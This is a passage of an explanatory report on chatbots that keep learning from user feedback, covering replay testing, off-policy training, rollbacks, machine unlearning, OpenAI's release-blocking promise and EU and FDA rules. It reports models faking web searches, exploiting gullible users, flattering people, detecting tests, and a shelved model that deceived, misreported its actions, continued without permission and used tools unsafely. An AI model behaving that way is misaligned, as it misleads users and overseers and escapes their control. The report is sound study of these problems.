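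The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, some of which they have since fixed.

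The same behaviour is also the best evidence for the method. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that release. Tests for known failures can't catch a new one. But this is only one example of a fairly common problem, and the researchers already knew about it when they tested the search.

Replays should suit a chatbot that learns from its users, because they include the kinds of people who shaped its behaviour. The chatbot that learned to exploit gullible simulated users passed standard tests partly because those tests included no gullible users. Models can also tell standard tests from real use. When asked to do so, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the examples from every type of standard test, and only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replays was much closer to the rate for real conversations.

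But the grader still has to recognise the harm, and in the experiments with simulated users a judge model often missed subtle nudging. The users' messages are also fixed in advance, so a replay can't show whether people become more dependent or more extreme after weeks with the candidate. A random sample can also miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

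Williams and colleagues found that the typical change in a problem's frequency was larger while one model was in use than from one model to the next. New system prompts and other adjustments may explain some of the change during a single model's use. A company that only compares this month with last month could therefore blame an update for a change it didn't cause, or overlook one it did. This is another reason to keep some users on the old version during a release.

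### What delay gains

A company can wait before training on its data, before releasing the candidate model, or both. Waiting to train gives it time to find fake accounts and delete their ratings. It also lets the company see delayed consequences, so it can count a code edit as a failure if a bug appears a week later. Waiting to release gives staff time to use the candidate and investigate vague doubts like those OpenAI's testers had in April 2025.

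Delaying an update helps only if someone uses the time to look for problems. Patient attackers can make their accounts look ordinary for months, and users may not complain about a harmful chatbot habit that they like.

Automated tests can keep up with faster updates. The Decoder reported in April 2025 that OpenAI planned tests that would keep pace with rapid development, supplemented by more detailed reviews. But faster testing wouldn't have caught the sycophantic update released later that month, because none of the tests tracked sycophancy. The regression tests that missed lies had a similar gap in what they measured.

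### Why Cursor wants fresh data

Jackson and colleagues argue that updating Cursor's coding agent every five hours makes training more stable because it helps keep the data on-policy, meaning that the data comes from the same version of the model that the company is training. Data from a different version is off-policy.

To see why this matters, suppose that an older version $\mu$ wrote the replies and the company is training a newer version $\pi$. It wants to know the average reward for the newer version's replies, and can in principle work this out by reweighting the old ones:

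$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,R(x,y)\right].$$

The fraction is a product of one factor per token in the reply. If the newer version is 1% more likely than the old one to write each token of a 500-token reply, that reply gets a weight of $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. If it is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.007. A few old replies can therefore dominate the update. Developers can cap the weights, but this introduces some bias into the estimate.

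Jackson and colleagues write that users' reactions are a noisy signal even when the data is on-policy, and that large batches are needed to make progress. They expect off-policy data to make training harder and to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. This is plausible, but they don't report an experiment comparing fast updates with slow ones.

Delay alone doesn't make data off-policy, which weakens the off-policy argument against delay. A company could collect a month of ratings for one version, spend two weeks looking for fake accounts, and then train that same version. The data would still be on-policy when training began, because the model hadn't changed. The main drawback is that the company gets fewer updates. It must improve the model more slowly or take a larger step each time, and during a large step the model moves away from the version that wrote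 the replies.

Delay also makes the data less current. Meta's reward models for its AI characters lost accuracy within weeks as the characters and conversations changed.

The two speeds favour different harms:

| Problem | With frequent updates | With delayed updates |
|---|---|---|
| Organised attack | Attackers soon see what works and can adjust | The company has time to find the accounts, though patient attackers can wait |
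| Slow drift | Many small changes, each hard to detect | Fewer, larger changes that are easier to detect |
| Harm that appears later | The model may learn from an apparent success | The company can correct the label before training |
| Fault in the live version | A retrained model can replace it the same day | Users may have the fault until the next release |
| Outdated facts | The model can catch up quickly | The model stays wrong for longer |

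The fourth row is a weaker reason for fast learning than it looks, because a company can repair mistakes quickly even if its chatbot learns slowly. OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's sycophancy by changing the system prompt and then restored the old model, and neither step required new training.

Cursor may have to wait longer for feedback anyway. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work on longer tasks in the background, so users will return to them only every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be clearer because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

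### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring a checkpoint brings back the old weights exactly, but it also removes everything useful that the newer version had learned. If a fault appeared in one update, the company can restore the version before it, but if the model drifted slowly, the company has to decide how far back to go. Cursor's cycle could produce roughly 1,750 checkpoints in a year. If a fault grew steadily, about 11 tests would be enough to find where it passed an acceptable level, since each test could rule out half of the remaining checkpoints. However, this requires the company to have kept the checkpoints, and real drift may not be steady.

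A rollback can't reverse what users have already done. It doesn't restore the job of someone who quit because the chatbot praised the idea. If users have come to expect flattery, they may also give the restored version lower ratings for answers they would once have liked. Code from the faulty version stays in people's programs, and text it generated that people posted online may end up in the pre-training data of later models.

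Restoring an earlier version of the model doesn't remove stored memories, because they are not part of the weights. If a faulty version wrote in its notes that a user "has a rare gift for investing", the restored version will read the same note. The company could label every memory with the version that wrote it, then delete or recheck those from the faulty one. It would also have to check for memories that users or websites planted.

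A company that rolls back a faulty version may forget about the training logs, which still contain that version's conversations and ratings. If these go into the next training batch, they could bring the same fault back into the restored model. If the batch drew evenly on 30 days of conversations and the faulty version had been live for four of them, about 13% of the data would come from that version. If the fault had made the version more popular with users, its share of the positive ratings would probably be even larger.

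To prevent this, the company needs the record from the first step of the guarded release. It can then remove the faulty version's replies and any ratings from suspicious accounts, and retrain any reward model that learned from them. It also needs to check conversations that began with the faulty version and continued after the rollback, because a model can copy the style of earlier replies, as Meta's AI characters did with emojis. OpenAI's account of its 2025 rollback explains how it restored the old version, but not what it did with the ratings collected in the meantime.

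Rolling back a model can also cause technical problems if the surrounding product has changed. OpenAI needed a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, partly to avoid such problems.

### Removing one person's influence

Sometimes a company wants to remove the influence of one attacker, or of a user who has asked it to delete their data, without losing everything else the model has learned. Researchers call this machine unlearning. The most reliable method is to go back to the last checkpoint before the model was trained on that person's data and repeat all the later training without it. If the data entered in the third of twelve updates, the company has to repeat updates three through twelve.

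Even this leaves some of the attacker's indirect influence in place. After the third update, other people talked to a model the attacker had helped to shape, and their conversations became training data for later updates. Removing the attacker's own messages doesn't change what those people saw or how they reacted.

*Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, proposes a design that requires less retraining. It divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove one person's data, the developer retrains only the model that used it. Keeping 20 full copies of a large chatbot would be expensive, but 20 adapters on one base model would cost much less.

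Other methods try to make a finished model forget, usually by training it further so that the unwanted answers become less likely. Several tests suggest that these methods often hide information instead of removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely, which companies commonly do to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid much of it.

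Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the rest. A later update could therefore bring back something a company thought it had removed, a problem that matters even more for a chatbot that keeps learning.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), by Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues, tested unlearning methods on poisoned training data, the case closest to a hostile user. Even with exact knowledge of which examples were poisoned and a fairly large computing budget, the methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of attack from image classifiers and language models. A real company would usually know less about which examples were poisoned.

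If each user has a separate adapter and their data has changed only that adapter, deleting it removes their influence from the weights completely. Separate adapters also keep a hostile user from affecting anyone else. However, users can't benefit from each other's corrections, which seemed to be the main advantage of changing the weights in the tests of OpenClaw-RL. A company might therefore use separate adapters for personal preferences and update the shared weights only with lessons it has reviewed.

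### OpenAI's promise to block releases

After the sycophantic update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as formal reasons to block a release. It had previously used tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block launches directly. It also committed to blocking a release on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if the results from users looked good. The company planned to let users opt in to an early test and give direct feedback, and promised to describe the known limitations of even small updates.

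The most prominent public evidence about this promise came in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing (CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026)). The model was meant for ChatGPT and the coding product Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a system follows human intentions.

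*OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the cancelled model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) also reports high levels of deception.

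Deception was on the list from May 2025, so OpenAI kept its promise, at least in this case. None of these reports suggests that training on user feedback caused the failure. Jain linked the problem to the model's greater persistence in completing tasks, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, published in Japan Today.

The decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle another sycophantic model. An agent that misreports its actions or uses tools without permission is an obvious danger to the company and its customers. A chatbot that flatters people may raise both ratings and usage, so OpenAI would give up more by blocking it, and doing so would seem less urgent. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions,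 and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the following day.

The promise is also voluntary. The Decoder reported that under OpenAI's separate framework for severe risks, an internal safety group advises but management makes the final decision. The company may also adjust that framework's requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so the rules could be weakened when they matter most.

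### European rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any loops that remain (European Commission's *Article 15*). Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities.

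It isn't obvious how these rules would apply to ratings. Flattery is a statistical bias, but a regulator might read "biased" as referring mainly to discrimination. It is also unclear whether someone who presses thumbs-up on a falsehood is exploiting a vulnerability, since the company offers that feature to everyone. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems with Article 15 and with the separate provisions for general-purpose models.

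The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, sets these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses listed in the act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for use by public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

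Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every update to a system that keeps learning changes its weights, but its design, including the way it learns, might stay the same for years. A company could therefore argue that ordinary learning never ends the exemption, but it isn't clear whether a regulator would agree.

Most general chatbots fall outside Article 15 because they aren't high-risk, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. It covers AI in products already subject to safety laws (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*) and systems intended for uses the regulation lists. A chatbot sold for general conversation is neither. If an employer turned one into a tool for ranking job applicants, it could become high-risk, and the employer could take on the developer's legal duties. Even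 a system for a listed use can be exempt if, for example, it only does preparatory work for an assessment, but not if it profiles people (Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*).

The companies behind the largest chatbots have other duties under the act as developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company plans to meet these duties and similar requirements in California. It covers harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks and loss of control. Manipulation that a chatbot learns from users' approval could count as harmful manipulation if severe enough, but ordinary flattery probably would not.

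High-risk systems will also need monitoring after release. According to the AI Act Explorer, the act's introductory text describes this as a way to deal more quickly with risks from systems that continue to learn. Developers must report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to health, property or critical infrastructure, but a gradual decline in honesty could continue for a long time without causing such an incident.

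### Approving changes in advance

Article 43(4) of the AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that keep learning, because requiring a full new assessment after every update would make frequent learning almost impossible. Changes that the developer specified at the first assessment and documented don't count as a "substantial modification", so they don't require a new assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version of this idea for medical devices. Congress gave it explicit authority in 2022 to approve a "predetermined change control plan", and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance for devices that use AI. The manufacturer has to describe the planned changes, explain how it will collect data and how it will retrain, test and release each update, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make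 those changes without applying again. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

Approving planned updates in advance works best when the manufacturer can define success. A company might plan to retrain a program that detects tumours on scans from new hospitals and release each update only if its accuracy stays above a certain level. A plan to "learn to give answers that users prefer" is much harder to approve, because nobody knows in advance what the chatbot will learn. A chatbot company could still specify which data it will use, how far the model may move from a fixed earlier version and which test results will stop an update. The FDA doesn't require this of general chatbots, because they usually aren't medical devices.

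The warning by Goemans and colleagues about models that keep learning also applies to legal approval, because a regulator may approve a safe model that later becomes unsafe. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggest more monitoring after release, and more generally favour supplementing rules about models with rules about the companies and systems that use them. Their position paper doesn't measure how quickly an approval would become outdated.

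The argument is weaker for batch updates. Each candidate model stays fixed until its release, so a company willing to wait can test it as thoroughly as the first version. With an update every five hours, an outside regulator could hardly review each one, but it could approve the procedure and inspect the records.

Online updates are harder to regulate because they take effect before anyone can test them. A regulator could instead limit how far they spread, for example by requiring the company to keep each user's updates in a separate memory or adapter that it can delete.
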